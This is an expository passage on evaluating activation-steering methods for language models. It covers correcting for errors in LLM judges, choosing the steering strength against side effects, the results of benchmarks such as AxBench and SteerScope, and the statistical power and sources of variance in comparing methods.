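Agreement between different judges is stronger evidence than one judge's ratings, but the judges may share mistakes because they learned from similar text. Jafari and colleagues' three judges agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.81, although they used the scale differently, as people do. In Pan and colleagues' study, the correction raised the main method's net steering effect by 8.1 points when DeepSeek was the judge and by 9.5 points when the judge was a small Llama model they ran themselves, so the result doesn't depend on one company's model. Only the human check provides evidence on whether readers would notice the effect.

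Human checks are harder to interpret when people disagree among themselves. Suppose each person's score is the view that people share plus an unrelated personal error. If two people's scores have a correlation of 0.57, as in AxBench, one person's scores have a correlation with the shared view of

$$\sqrt{0.57} \approx 0.75$$

Even a perfect judge would then have a correlation of only 0.75 with an individual rater. AxBench's judge reached 0.58, which implies a correlation with the shared view of 0.58/0.75, or about 0.77. By this estimate the judge is about as accurate as one person, while the average of five people would have a correlation of about 0.93 with the shared view. Calling the judge five times doesn't replace five people, because its systematic errors stay the same.

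### Correcting for a judge's mistakes

If researchers know how often a judge makes each kind of mistake, they can estimate the true success rate from the reported one. Epidemiologists do the same when they use an imperfect test to estimate how common a disease is.

Suppose people label a sample of kettle answers as nostalgic or not. The judge recognises 90% of the nostalgic answers and correctly rejects 80% of the others. Call these two rates $s$ and $c$. If a share $p$ of a method's answers is truly nostalgic, the judge reports

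$$r = s\,p + (1-c)(1-p)$$

The first term covers nostalgic answers that the judge recognises, and the second covers plain answers that it wrongly accepts. Solving for $p$ gives

$$p = \frac{r + c - 1}{s + c - 1}$$

If the judge reports success rates of 70% for method X and 50% for method Y, the corrected rates are

$$p_X = \frac{0.70 + 0.80 - 1}{0.90 + 0.80 - 1} \approx 0.71 \qquad p_Y = \frac{0.50 + 0.80 - 1}{0.90 + 0.80 - 1} \approx 0.43$$

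Method X's rate barely changes, because the judge misses about as many nostalgic answers as it accepts plain ones. Method Y produces more plain answers, so more of its reported successes are false. The gap between the methods grows from 20 points to about 29.

The correction also increases uncertainty. Dividing by 0.70 makes the random error in each reported rate about 1.4 times as large, and the judge's error rates are themselves estimates. If people labelled only 50 plain answers and the judge rejected 40 of them, the 95% interval for $c$ would run from about 67% to 89%. Over that range, X's corrected rate varies from 65% to 75% and Y's from 30% to 49%. With the original error rates, any reported rate below 20% would give a negative corrected rate, which usually means that the error rates came from a different kind of text.

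### When one method causes more mistakes

If the judge is better than guessing, correcting every method's score with the same error rates can't change the methods' order. The correction therefore can't fix a ranking that is wrong because the judge makes more mistakes on one method's outputs.

Suppose method X often repeats the word "nostalgic" in otherwise plain answers. The judge still correctly rejects 80% of Y's plain answers but only 40% of X's. It recognises 90% of the truly nostalgic answers from both methods. With these error rates, X's true success rate is

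$$p_X = \frac{0.70 + 0.40 - 1}{0.90 + 0.40 - 1} \approx 0.33$$

Method Y's is still 43%, so Y is the better method. The shared correction would have given X 71% and increased its false lead.

Macocco and colleagues found that activation steering makes outputs less fluent, partly because they become repetitive. A judge that gives credit for repeated keywords would therefore favour activation steering over prompting. It could also favour stronger steering within a single method, since stronger steering tends to produce more repetition.

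People therefore need to label outputs from each method separately, at the steering strength used in the comparison. The sample should include answers the judge rejected as well as ones it accepted, because otherwise the labels can't show how many nostalgic answers the judge missed. None of the agreement figures in the table of human checks is broken down by steering method, so they can't rule out this problem.

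For scores on a scale, researchers can correct each method's average. They have people rate a random sample of its outputs, subtract the judge's average on that sample from the human average, and add the result to the judge's average for all the outputs. Suppose the judge gives X an average of 1.4 out of 2 and Y an average of 1.2. If people score X's sample 0.5 points lower than the judge does and Y's sample 0.1 points lower, the corrected averages are 0.9 and 1.1, so Y scores higher. This correction doesn't assume that the judge makes the same mistakes on both methods. Its precision depends mainly on the number of human ratings, so with only 20 rated outputs per method, its margin of error could be larger than the difference between X and Y.

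## Choosing the steering strength and weighing effect against damage

Stronger steering usually makes the intended content or style more noticeable and the rest of the answer worse. When Wu and colleagues raised the steering strength in AxBench, answers became less relevant to the instruction with every vector method they tested. The concept mostly kept growing stronger when vectors were added in the later layers of the two models, but it peaked and then faded when they were added in the earlier layers. Any comparison of two methods therefore depends on the strength used for each.

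Giving both methods the same strength doesn't solve this, because their strengths have no common unit. In SteerScope, a set of tests Yang and colleagues published in October 2026, the candidate strengths for the smaller model run from 0.04 to 1 for Spherical Steering and from 10 to 1,100 for StepODESteer, so the highest value for Spherical Steering is a tenth of the lowest for StepODESteer.

### Two methods at four strengths

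Suppose raters use the kettle rubric to score two made-up methods, X and Y, at four steering strengths. The table gives the average scores, from 0 to 2. Readability is the same for both methods at every strength.

| Strength | X, nostalgia | X, usefulness | Y, nostalgia | Y, usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
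| 4 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.7 | 0.2 |

X reaches 1.3 for nostalgia with a usefulness of 1.6, while Y's usefulness has fallen to 1.2 by the time it reaches 1.4 for nostalgia. A study that used the same strength for both and rated only nostalgia would always rank Y higher, because Y is more nostalgic at every strength.

One fairer approach is to tune each method by choosing the strength that gives it the best result. If the researcher adds the two scores, X does best at strength 3 with 2.9 and Y at strength 1 with 2.8, so X wins narrowly. The researcher should tune on one set of instructions and test on another, because the best score among several strengths is partly due to luck. Tuning also requires a rule for combining the scores, and a different rule could change the chosen strengths and the winner.

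The researcher can instead set a limit on damage and compare how much of the target each method produces within it. If usefulness must stay at 1.5 or above, X reaches 1.3 for nostalgia and Y reaches 1.0. If it must stay at 1.8 or above, X reaches 0.9 and Y reaches 1.0. The limit should depend on the intended use, since a short story can lose more usefulness than a manufacturer's help page. Diallo and colleagues reasoned similarly when they recommended a strength of about 0.15 for emotions because the text was still comprehensible.

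With a trade-off curve, the researcher doesn't have to choose a limit in advance. The researcher plots nostalgia against usefulness, with one point per strength, and joins the points for each method. Readers can then apply their own limit. If one method's curve lies above the other's everywhere, that method is better under any limit. Here the curves cross, so which method is better depends on how much usefulness the reader is willing to lose. The main drawback is that raters have to judge outputs at every strength.

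### AxBench: a separate strength for every concept

Wu and colleagues tuned each method separately for each concept. They tested layers 10 and 20 of Gemma-2-2B and layers 20 and 31 of Gemma-2-9B, using 500 concepts per layer. The concepts include "references to rental services and associated equipment" and layout attributes in user interfaces. For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 texts expressing it, and the researchers added 72 ordinary answers from the model they planned to steer.

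They then drew ten everyday instructions per concept and answered each one at 14 strengths, from 0.2 to 5, with up to 128 tokens per answer. They multiplied each strength by the largest activation they had found along the vector, so the same strength could steer different concepts by different amounts. They used five of the ten instructions to choose the strength with the highest combined score, and the other five to calculate the final score. Prompting and finetuning have no strength to tune in this setup, so each method produced one answer per test instruction.

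The table gives the average combined scores, out of 2, for the main methods. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, trains a single vector both to detect the concept and to make the model write about it. LoReFT trains a small set of changes to the activations, and LoRA trains a small set of additions to the parameters.

| Method | Average | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 |
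|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT | 0.741 | 0.701 | 0.722 | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| LoRA | 0.615 | 0.637 | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference of averages | 0.239 | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.165 | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 |

Finetuning all the parameters averaged 0.676, but only on the smaller model and with 20 concepts.

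Prompting's lead comes mostly from the results on the larger model, Gemma-2-9B. On Gemma-2-2B, LoReFT matches prompting, and ReFT-r1 at layer 10 comes close. On Gemma-2-9B, prompting improves by about half, probably because the larger model follows instructions better, while ReFT-r1 doesn't improve. Tuning can't explain prompting's lead, because the vector methods were tuned over 14 steering strengths and prompting had only one attempt.

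Other choices may have made the vectors steer less well. For ReFT-r1 and several other methods, the researchers chose the training settings that were best at detecting concepts, which are not necessarily the best for steering. They also sampled text without a repetition penalty, although earlier steering studies often used one. They argue that sampling without the penalty is closer to how people normally use a language model.

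The conclusion that activation steering trails finetuning also depends on whether LoReFT counts as finetuning. Wu and colleagues classify it that way, but it changes activations while the model generates, and Yang and colleagues list it among the activation steering methods. If it is an activation steering method, it is the best one in AxBench, where it scores 0.741 and beats LoRA.

AxBench also reports win rates. For each concept, Wu and colleagues compared a method's combined score with that of the sparse autoencoder and counted a tie as half a win. No judge compared the outputs side by side. Prompting had a win rate of 94.5%. For ReFT-r1 and the difference of averages, the results table gives 81.8% and 58.7%, but the paper's text gives 88.0% and 61.6%.

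These win rates add no new judgements, and ties make them hard to interpret. One trained vector averaged only 0.001 at layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, so it must have scored zero on all but a few of the 500 concepts. Yet its win rate against the sparse autoencoder was 32.0%. Nearly all of that must come from ties, which count as half a win, so the sparse autoencoder must also have scored zero on roughly 64% of the concepts.

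### What the combined score rewards

The combined score is the harmonic mean of the marks for concept ($C$), instruction ($I$) and fluency ($F$):

$$O = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{C} + \frac{1}{I} + \frac{1}{F}}$$

If any mark is zero, $O$ is zero. Marks of 2, 2 and 1 give

$$O = \frac{3}{0.5 + 0.5 + 1} = 1.5$$

One output can score only 0, 1, 1.2, 1.5 or 2. In one of AxBench's examples, a prompt asked for "positive sentiments", and the model explained natural selection by comparing nature to a sculptor revealing a statue's beauty. The judge gave this answer 1 for the concept and 2 for each of the other two questions, so it scored 1.5 rather than the ordinary average of 1.67.

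An output that gets no zeros on any question scores at least 1 overall. If the researchers scored each output before averaging, as their description suggests, each method's average in the table is therefore an upper limit on the share of its outputs with no zeros. That limit is 16.5% for the sparse autoencoder and 89.4% for prompting, so at least one prompted output in ten got a zero on some question.

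The order of the calculation matters. Suppose half of a method's outputs get marks of 2, 0 and 2 because they are nostalgic and fluent but ignore the question. The other half get 0, 2 and 2 because they are plain, helpful answers about kettles. Averaging the marks first gives 1 for the concept, 1 for the instruction and 2 for fluency:

$$O = \frac{3}{1 + 1 + 0.5} = 1.2$$

Scoring each output first gives zero every time, and the average is zero.

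Averaging first lets a good quality in one answer make up for its absence in another. This could be reasonable for a chatbot whose personality should come through over a long conversation, even if some replies are plain. Scoring each output first is suitable when every answer has to succeed by itself, as when someone asks one question about a kettle and reads one reply. Yang and colleagues state that they score each output first.

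Both versions give the three questions equal weight, so losing a point for fluency lowers the score as much as losing a point for the concept. Scoring each output first also gives all complete failures the same score. Under the kettle rubric, method B's answer about the grandmother scores 1.5, while the unsteered answer and method A's repetitive one both score 0, so the rule can't show that method A made the answer worse.

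This can distort the choice of strength. Suppose gentle steering produces five helpful answers with no nostalgia, and strong steering produces four unreadable answers and one that scores 1 on every question. The gentle setting averages 0 and the strong one 0.2, so tuning selects the strong one. Most developers would prefer the gentle setting, or no steering at all. Some of the damage that a benchmark like AxBench measures for weak methods may come from this rule.

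### One strength for every situation

Tuning the strength for each concept is realistic for a company that wants one fixed tone and can afford to test it, but less so when users name their own targets or when instructions vary widely. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (Ding, Hu and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives each method one calibrated strength and keeps it for all later tests of the same behaviour. It tests four steering methods on six models and eight behaviours, including refusal and sycophancy.

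They choose the strength that gives the most control on separate calibration data, and when several strengths do about equally well, they prefer one where nearby strengths also work. They then run three pass-or-fail checks on the method: whether steering produces the intended behaviour, whether it leaves general abilities mostly intact, and whether it still works when the prompt changes, for example when it is translated or given a role-playing introduction.

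Steering methods can differ widely in effect, even when each is used at its own chosen strength. In tests of steering towards hallucination, the unsteered Llama-2-7B-Chat picked the intended answer in 58% of cases. Contrastive activation addition raised this to 84%, while a vector from principal component analysis, which uses the main pattern of variation in the activations, lowered it to 28%. Steering at a calibrated strength can therefore do worse than not steering. When Ding and colleagues added a role-playing introduction, the control score for contrastive activation addition fell from 0.78 to 0.67. The unsteered model scored 0.59 without the introduction.

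The procedure is a flawed way to weigh effect against damage, because it fixes the strength before anyone looks at the damage. In the kettle table, it would choose strength 4 for method X because nostalgia is highest there. X would then fail a check that required a usefulness of at least 1.5, although it would have passed at strength 3 with nearly as much nostalgia. Choosing the strength with the largest effect among those that pass the check would avoid this. The benchmark also uses only multiple-choice questions, so it can't show whether free text stays readable at the chosen strength.

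In a test on free text, Yang and colleagues chose one strength per method using English instructions and kept it for the same instructions in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. For the difference of averages on Gemma-2-2B, the concept score rose by about 0.31 both in English and in the other languages, but the loss in relevance grew from 0.27 to 0.61 and the loss in fluency from 0.26 to 0.58. Prompting reduced relevance much less, by 0.11 in English and 0.20 in the other languages. A strength that is acceptable for one kind of instruction can therefore be too high for another, and checking only the target effect would not reveal this.

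### SteerScope: effect against eleven kinds of damage

SteerScope covers 23 methods, including prompting and finetuning, and 15 measures. One is the concept score, and eleven measure side effects. The other three measure how well steering carries over to other languages, how much training data it needs, and how much the result depends on the choice of training examples.

The side effects include relevance and fluency, but also knowledge, mathematics, language understanding, obeying precise instructions, truthfulness, two forms of social bias, compliance with harmful requests and refusal of harmless ones. Yang and colleagues subtract the steered score from the unsteered one, divide by the length of the scale, and average the eleven results:

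$$D = \frac{1}{11}\sum_{j=1}^{11} \frac{x_{0,j} - x_{\alpha,j}}{s_j}$$

Here $x_{0,j}$ is the unsteered score on measure $j$, $x_{\alpha,j}$ is the score at strength $\alpha$, and $s_j$ is the length of the scale. The subtraction is reversed for measures where a lower score is better. A value of 0.10 means that scores worsened by an average of 10% of the scale length.

They plot this damage against the concept score at every strength. For methods with an adjustable strength, more effect generally came with more damage. Methods that train their vectors on the steering task usually achieved a higher concept score for the same damage than methods that compute a direction from activations without this training. The strongest activation method was A-PSR, which trains a vector for every layer and varies the steering strength from token to token. On Gemma-2-9B it raised the concept score by 1.30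 points out of 2, with an average damage of 0.12.

No activation method expressed the concept more strongly than prompting without also doing more damage, on either model. But A-PSR did express the concept more strongly, so prompting wasn't better than every activation method on both strength and damage. Someone who wants the strongest possible effect could reasonably accept A-PSR's side effects.

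Averaging eleven measures can also hide concentrated damage. If steering took 33 percentage points off the mathematics score and changed nothing else, the average damage would be only 0.03. To check how much the equal weights matter, Yang and colleagues recalculated the damage with a million random sets of weights. When all sets of weights were equally likely, some other method beat prompting on both effect and damage for fewer than 0.2% of the sets on either Gemma-2-2B or Gemma-2-9B. When most of the weight fell on a few measures, this happened for about 11% of the sets on Gemma-2-2B and 8% on Gemma-2-9B. A developer who cares about only one or two abilities should therefore look at the curves for those abilities separately.

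The table shows how the choice of score changes the ranking of methods. The results are for Gemma-2-9B, with 50 concepts, English instructions and each method tested at one strength. Each figure is a change from the unsteered model on a scale from 0 to 2.

| Method | Gain in concept | Loss in relevance | Loss in fluency | Gain in combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-PSR | 1.41 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.18 |
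| Prompt written by a model | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 1.03 |
| Fixed prompt | 1.45 | 0.51 | −0.03 | 0.98 |
| LoReFT | 1.23 | 0.39 | 0.13 | 0.92 |
| ReFT-r1 | 1.24 | 0.91 | 0.22 | 0.58 |
| Difference of averages | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.35 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| Random vector | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

The fixed prompt has the highest concept score, and A-PSR has the highest combined score. Among the strong methods, the model-written prompt reduces relevance the least. ReFT-r1 expresses the concept more than the model-written prompt does, but its answers are much less relevant.

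### Choosing what to compare with

The unsteered model is the baseline for both effect and damage, but Wu and colleagues leave it out of their table of steering results and use the sparse autoencoder as the reference for win rates. A win rate above 50% in AxBench therefore means only that a method beat a weak competitor, and its outputs may still be worse for the reader than unsteered ones.

Comparison with a random vector helps separate the effect of a particular direction from the effect of disturbing the model. Yang and colleagues made their random vector by shuffling which training texts counted as examples of the concept, then taking the difference between the two groups' averages. On Gemma-2-9B, this vector raised the combined score by 0.027. Spherical Steering raised it by 0.022 and another method, AUSteer, lowered it by 0.012, so neither did better than the random vector.

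The random vector did little damage at a strength of 1.4, while the real difference of averages lowered relevance by 0.38 points at 1.2. This suggests that the damage came from the vector's direction. To confirm this, researchers would have to check that both vectors changed the activations by a similar amount, because similar strengths don't guarantee that.

Prompting is the most important baseline for a developer because it needs no access to the model's activations and no training examples. Whether another method beats it can depend on how many training examples that method gets. With 144 texts per concept, A-PSR beat prompting on the combined score, 1.18 to 1.03, on Gemma-2-9B. In a separate test with 24 texts per concept, it lost, 0.91 to 1.06. The same reversal happened on Gemma-2-2B. The two tests used different sampling settings, but prompting's score barely changed on Gemma-2-9B,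 so the smaller training set probably explains most of A-PSR's drop.

The wording of the prompt also matters. AxBench had GPT-4o-mini write a prompt for each concept, with instructions to make the steered model mention the concept "even if it doesn't directly answer the question or seems out of context". This is close to what AxBench's judge rewards, because the judge ignores coherence when it scores the concept and checks relevance only by topic.

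This probably explains little of prompting's lead over the trained methods. ReFT-r1, LoReFT, LoRA and the difference of averages all learn from texts that GPT-4o-mini wrote with similar permission, as it was told to include the concept even if the result was "not fully coherent". The sparse autoencoder's vector comes from earlier training without such texts, so the permission could explain part of prompting's lead over that method.

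SteerScope's two prompts give some evidence of whether permission to go off topic improves scores. One prompt is written by a model and follows AxBench's instructions. The other is fixed and more blunt, demanding content related to the concept even if it makes no sense. On Gemma-2-9B, the fixed prompt raised the concept score further but lowered relevance so much that the combined score was slightly lower. On Gemma-2-2B, it did worse on both concept and relevance. Permission to go off topic therefore doesn't guarantee a better result under this scoring, although the prompts also differ in length and detail, which may affect the scores.

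Neither benchmark tests a prompt without the licence. A test could compare AxBench's prompt with one such as "Answer the question fully, in a nostalgic tone", with raters judging whether a reader could descale a kettle using only the answer. If prompting still led on that question, the licence would not be the reason. SteerScope already provides some support for prompting's lead, because prompting's average damage is low across measures that include knowledge, mathematics and safety, which AxBench's judge does not score.

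### Four requirements from 2024

Before these benchmarks existed, Pres and colleagues proposed that an evaluation of steering should test open-ended text, account for the probabilities with which the model chooses its words, allow comparisons between different target behaviours, and include an informative baseline.

AxBench and SteerScope both rate open-ended text and use the same scale for hundreds of concepts. FaithSteer-BENCH compares eight behaviours on one scale but returns to multiple choice. All three include baselines, though AxBench leaves the unsteered model out of its main results. The requirement about probabilities has had the least influence on how researchers rate free text. AxBench and SteerScope judge one sampled answer for each instruction and strength, so a model equally likely to write a nostalgic or a plain answer may get either score. This luck mostly averages out over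 500 concepts, but it matters more when five answers decide the strength for a concept.

The four properties don't cover side effects or how to choose the strength. In their tests of contrastive activation addition, Pres and colleagues took published vectors for one layer of Llama 2 7B Chat and multiplied them all by 2. They found that several vectors were weaker than previously reported, but a different multiplier might have given another result.

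Their measure recorded separately how far steering raised the probability of texts that match the target and how far it lowered the probability of texts that oppose it. The vector for short-sightedness made far-sighted texts less likely, as intended, but also made short-sighted texts slightly less likely. This would have looked like success in a score based only on the gap between the two groups. Repeating the measurement at several strengths would show whether weaker steering can make far-sighted texts less likely without doing the same to short-sighted ones.

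## Deciding whether a difference between methods is real

If raters prefer method B's answer to method A's in 58 of 100 pairs, B may be the better method, or the result may be due to chance in which instructions, sampled texts and raters the study used. A second study would give a different figure. Researchers can estimate how different it would be only if they account for everything that could change between studies.

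### Five sources of variation

| Source | Example | What reduces the error |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | B may suit nostalgia but not sarcasm | More targets |
| Instructions | A question about kettles invites memories more readily than one about tax forms | More instructions per target |
| Sampled texts | The same model, vector and instruction give a different answer each time | Several outputs per instruction |
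| Raters | One rater has a weakness for grandmothers | More raters, each judging both methods |
| Training runs | Building the vector again with another random seed gives a slightly different vector | Several vectors per target |

Studies most often have too few targets, and the choice of targets can reverse a ranking. In *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026) steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 512 concepts, including about 100 fears, such as a fear of mushrooms, and about 100 moods. They built each vector from the activations at one position in the prompt and tried several positions. Vectors from one position succeeded on 74.5% of the questions about fears and 72.5% of those about moods. Vectors from another position succeeded on only 10.3% of the questions about fears but 99.0% of those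 about moods. Testing only fears would therefore have ranked these two positions in the opposite order from testing only moods.

The effect of steering also varies between prompts. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) found that steering raised the average score across its datasets but pushed between 29% and 43% of the samples in the wrong direction, depending on how the researchers built the vectors. On the six datasets where steering worked worst, about half the samples moved the wrong way. Some of this variation is predictable. According to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, steering works better for targets whose training examples shift the activations in similar directions. These differences between targets persist, so collecting more judgements on the same few targets won't average them out.

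### A thousand judgements on five targets

Suppose a study collects 200 judgements on each of five targets. Judgements on the same target tend to be alike, because if B handles nostalgia well it will win most of the nostalgia pairs. The correlation $\rho$ measures this. It is 0 if two judgements on the same target are no more alike than two on different targets, and 1 if all judgements on a target are the same. With $m$ judgements per target, $n$ judgements are worth only

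$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. If $\rho$ is 0.2, the thousand judgements are worth 1000/40.8, or about 25. They show quite precisely how the methods compare on these five targets, but say as little about a sixth as 25 judgements on 25 different targets would. The emotion-steering study by Diallo and colleagues has the same limit, since its more than 7,000 ratings cover six emotions and 19 prompts.

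### How many judgements a study needs

Researchers usually plan for 80% power at the 5% level. This means that a study should detect a real difference of the stated size four times out of five, and should report a difference between equal methods only one time in 20. To tell a true win rate of 60% from 50%, the number of independent comparisons is

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5} + 0.84\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.4}}{0.6 - 0.5}\right)^2 \approx 194$$

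For a win rate of 55%, the same formula gives about 783, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of comparisons.

These figures assume one comparison per target. With ten comparisons per target and a correlation of 0.2 among them, the researcher needs 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8 times as many judgements, or about 543 instead of 194, over 55 targets.

| Judgements per target | Total judgements | Targets |
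|---|---|---|
| 1 | 194 | 194 |
| 5 | 349 | 70 |
| 10 | 543 | 55 |
| 50 | 2,095 | 42 |
| 200 | 7,915 | 40 |

The comparison needs at least 39 targets, however many judgements each one receives. That minimum assumes a correlation of 0.2, and the required sample depends heavily on this assumption. With ten judgements per target, a correlation of 0.05 would require 281 judgements over 29 targets, and a correlation of 0.5 would require 1,067 over 107. A small pilot study can provide a rough estimate of the correlation.

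### Pairing and resampling

Giving both methods the same instructions makes a comparison more precise without requiring more outputs. If both methods do well on some instructions and badly on others, subtracting one method's score from the other's on each instruction removes the variation they share. When the two methods' scores vary equally and have a correlation of $r$ across instructions, this paired analysis needs only $1-r$ times as many instructions per method as an unpaired one to reach the same precision, so a correlation of 0.5 halves the number.

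Researchers can also average several outputs per instruction. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calculated the effect of pairing and averaging on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. For two typical models that solve about half the problems, the gap has to be 11 percentage points to be significant without either technique, 8 with one of them, and 2 to 4 with both. Averaging reduces the random variation from sampling answers but not from the choice of problems. When models were compared on the same questions, sampling answers was the larger source of variation on most of the tests Wang examined. Nobody seems to have measured this for ratings of steered text.

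Lowering the temperature to make the model's answers vary less is a poor substitute. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), which set out the formulas for paired and clustered standard errors, advises against it. The researcher would be measuring how the model writes at a setting users may never see.

Resampling by target gives an interval for the win rate without a formula. In a study with 60 targets, the researcher draws 60 targets at random, allowing repeats, and calculates the win rate from all their pairs. The researcher repeats this several thousand times and takes the middle 95% of the win rates as the interval. Drawing single judgements instead would treat them as independent and make the interval too narrow. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) similarly resamples whole questions together with all their paraphrases. The method needs a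 fair number of targets. Five targets allow only 126 different draws, and the resulting interval is unreliable.

### A model with a term for each source

Resampling by target does not account for the choice of raters. A mixed model can handle both, because it estimates how much of the variation comes from each source. For ratings, one such model is

$$y_{mtir} = \mu + \alpha_m + T_t + I_{ti} + R_r + U_{mt} + O_{mti} + V_{mr} + \varepsilon_{mtir}$$

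Here $y_{mtir}$ is the score that rater $r$ gives to method $m$'s output for instruction $i$ of target $t$.

| Term | What it absorbs |
|---|---|
| $\mu$ | The overall average |
| $\alpha_m$ | The method's average advantage, which the study is trying to measure |
| $T_t$ | Some targets are easier for every method |
| $I_{ti}$ | Some instructions invite the target whatever the method |
| $R_r$ | Some raters are more generous |
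| $U_{mt}$ | A method suits some targets better than others, or had a lucky training run for one of them |
| $O_{mti}$ | This particular output turned out well or badly |
| $V_{mr}$ | A rater likes one method's style |
| $\varepsilon_{mtir}$ | Everything else, including careless answers |

If every rater scores every output, $T$, $I$ and $R$ cancel out when the researcher subtracts A's average from B's. With $n_t$ targets, $n_i$ instructions per target and $n_r$ raters, the remaining variance of the difference is

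$$2\left(\frac{\sigma_U^2}{n_t} + \frac{\sigma_O^2}{n_t n_i} + \frac{\sigma_V^2}{n_r} + \frac{\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{n_t n_i n_r}\right)$$

Only more targets reduce the first part, and only more raters reduce the third. If $\sigma_U$ is 0.3 on the 0–2 scale and the study has five targets, the first part alone gives a standard error of 0.19, so differences below about 0.37 would stay within the margin of error however many instructions and raters the researcher added. For paired comparisons, a similar model predicts the log-odds that a rater chooses B, with terms for the target, the instruction and the rater.

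*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) recommends a simpler statistical model for exam questions grouped by subject, with terms for the language model, the subject and the question. Leaving out the question term raised the standard error of a difference from 0.0130 to 0.0157, because the analysis no longer paired the language models' results by question. The recommended model has no equivalent of $U_{mt}$, so in a steering comparison it would treat B's lead over A as the same for nostalgia as for sarcasm, and its intervals would be too narrow for claims about new targets.

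### Picking the best of 14 strengths

The highest of several noisy averages has usually had some luck. Suppose 14 steering strengths are equally good and each average score carries an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.2. The largest of 14 draws from a standard normal distribution is 1.70 on average, so the best strength will look better than it is by about

$$0.2 \times 1.70 = 0.34$$

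On AxBench's scale from 0 to 2, that is larger than the gap between many methods. A prompt with no strength to tune does not get this increase in score.

Scoring the chosen steering strength on new instructions removes the bias. The strength that scored highest was probably lucky on the old instructions, but that luck doesn't carry over to new ones, where the error in its score is zero on average. Another strength may still work better, but the new score is a fair estimate of how well the chosen one works.

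In *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much AxBench scores rise when the steering strength is chosen on the same instructions that are scored. One trained vector method on Gemma-2-9B averaged 0.877 with the benchmark's usual split into five tuning and five test instructions. It averaged 1.022 when they chose the strength on the same ten instructions that they scored. Some of the 0.145 gap may not be inflation, because ten instructions also allow a slightly better choice of strength than five.

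Davarmanesh and colleagues go further and pick the best strength separately for every question. For each concept, they asked the steered model five questions at several strengths, had GPT-4o mark each answer as 0 or 1, and kept the highest mark for each question. By this measure, their full method steered Llama 3.1 8B successfully about 95% of the time, compared with less than 50% for earlier methods. A user who has to set the strength before asking the question would probably see a lower rate, because this measure counts a question as a success if any of the strengths worked.

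The rule also favours methods with more attempts. If every answer had an independent 20% chance of success, a method would succeed on 74% of questions with six strengths and 89% with ten. The main comparison on this model used ten strengths for the newest version of the method, which weights training examples by the model's attention to the concept, and six for the unweighted version. Answers at neighbouring strengths resemble each other, so the real advantage should be smaller than the calculated one.

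Davarmanesh and colleagues also compared the two versions over the same range of strengths. The unweighted version still averaged 78% and the weighted one 95%, so the extra attempts don't explain the lead. However, for concepts about people who love a particular place, the unweighted version fell from 78% to 73% with the wider range, which suggests that some noise remains. Extra attempts can't lower a best-of score if the earlier answers and marks stay the same, so a rerun had probably changed some of them.

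### When the vector comes from one training run

Seeds can control the starting values of a trained vector, the order of its training examples, the sampled text, and the division of instructions into tuning and test sets. In the AxBench replication, Bao and colleagues repeated only that division, using ten seeds. The average score ranged from 0.831 to 0.906, with a standard deviation of 0.021.

They report that their own way of training the vector scored 0.886, which is 0.009 above this baseline's replicated average of 0.877. That is slightly below the 0.892 that the baseline's developers had published. For both methods, the standard deviation of scores across concepts was about 0.36. With 500 concepts, the two methods' scores would need a correlation of about 0.96 across concepts for a difference of 0.009 to be significant in a paired analysis. This comparison therefore gives no good reason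 to prefer either method, although the paper has stronger evidence for its other improvements.

In their main evaluation, Bao and colleagues trained each vector only once, as earlier AxBench studies did. They argue that the luck in individual runs averages out over 500 concepts. That is reasonable for the overall average, but not for a claim about a single concept or for a study of five concepts. If a researcher builds one nostalgia vector with method A and one with method B, and B's does better, testing them on even a thousand instructions can't show whether B's next vector would also beat A's.

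*Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026), which splits a steering vector into several more specific ones, repeated its procedure with a second seed. The same families of concepts appeared, but the number of vectors and their specificity changed. The new vectors again scored higher than a plain difference of averages for every model and layer tested. Two seeds are too few to estimate the variation well, but they show that this ranking didn't depend on one lucky run.

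### Many methods and few judges

Comparing many methods also makes it more likely that one will look better by chance. SteerScope's 23 methods form 253 pairs, so if all the methods were equally good, testing every pair at the 5% level would produce about 13 false differences on average. Mandujano Reyes simulated four equal models and found at least one false difference in 19% of the simulated studies. The Bonferroni correction, which sets a stricter threshold for each pair, reduced this to 4%. On real exam results from six models, five of the 15 pairs differed significantly without a correction and three with one. *evalci* (2026), a free software library, applies such corrections to every pair, including those a researcher might not report.

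With a single LLM judge, collecting more outputs improves precision only up to a point, because the judge may score one method higher just for its style. The term $V_{mr}$ in the mixed model represents this effect. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, estimated its size from 350,000 judgements by nine models, which scored other language models' answers from 0 to 5. With one judge and the usual number of questions, two systems had to differ by at least 0.41 to 1.24 points, depending on the benchmark, for the difference to be detectable. Among 60 improvements recovered from published papers, the median was 0.28 points.

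Many of those improvements may still be real, but one such score can't show that they are. The nine judges included a deliberately weak one, which may have raised the thresholds. On the other hand, a true difference equal to Anand's threshold would reach significance only about half the time. For a study to have 80% power, the true difference must be about 1.4 times as large.

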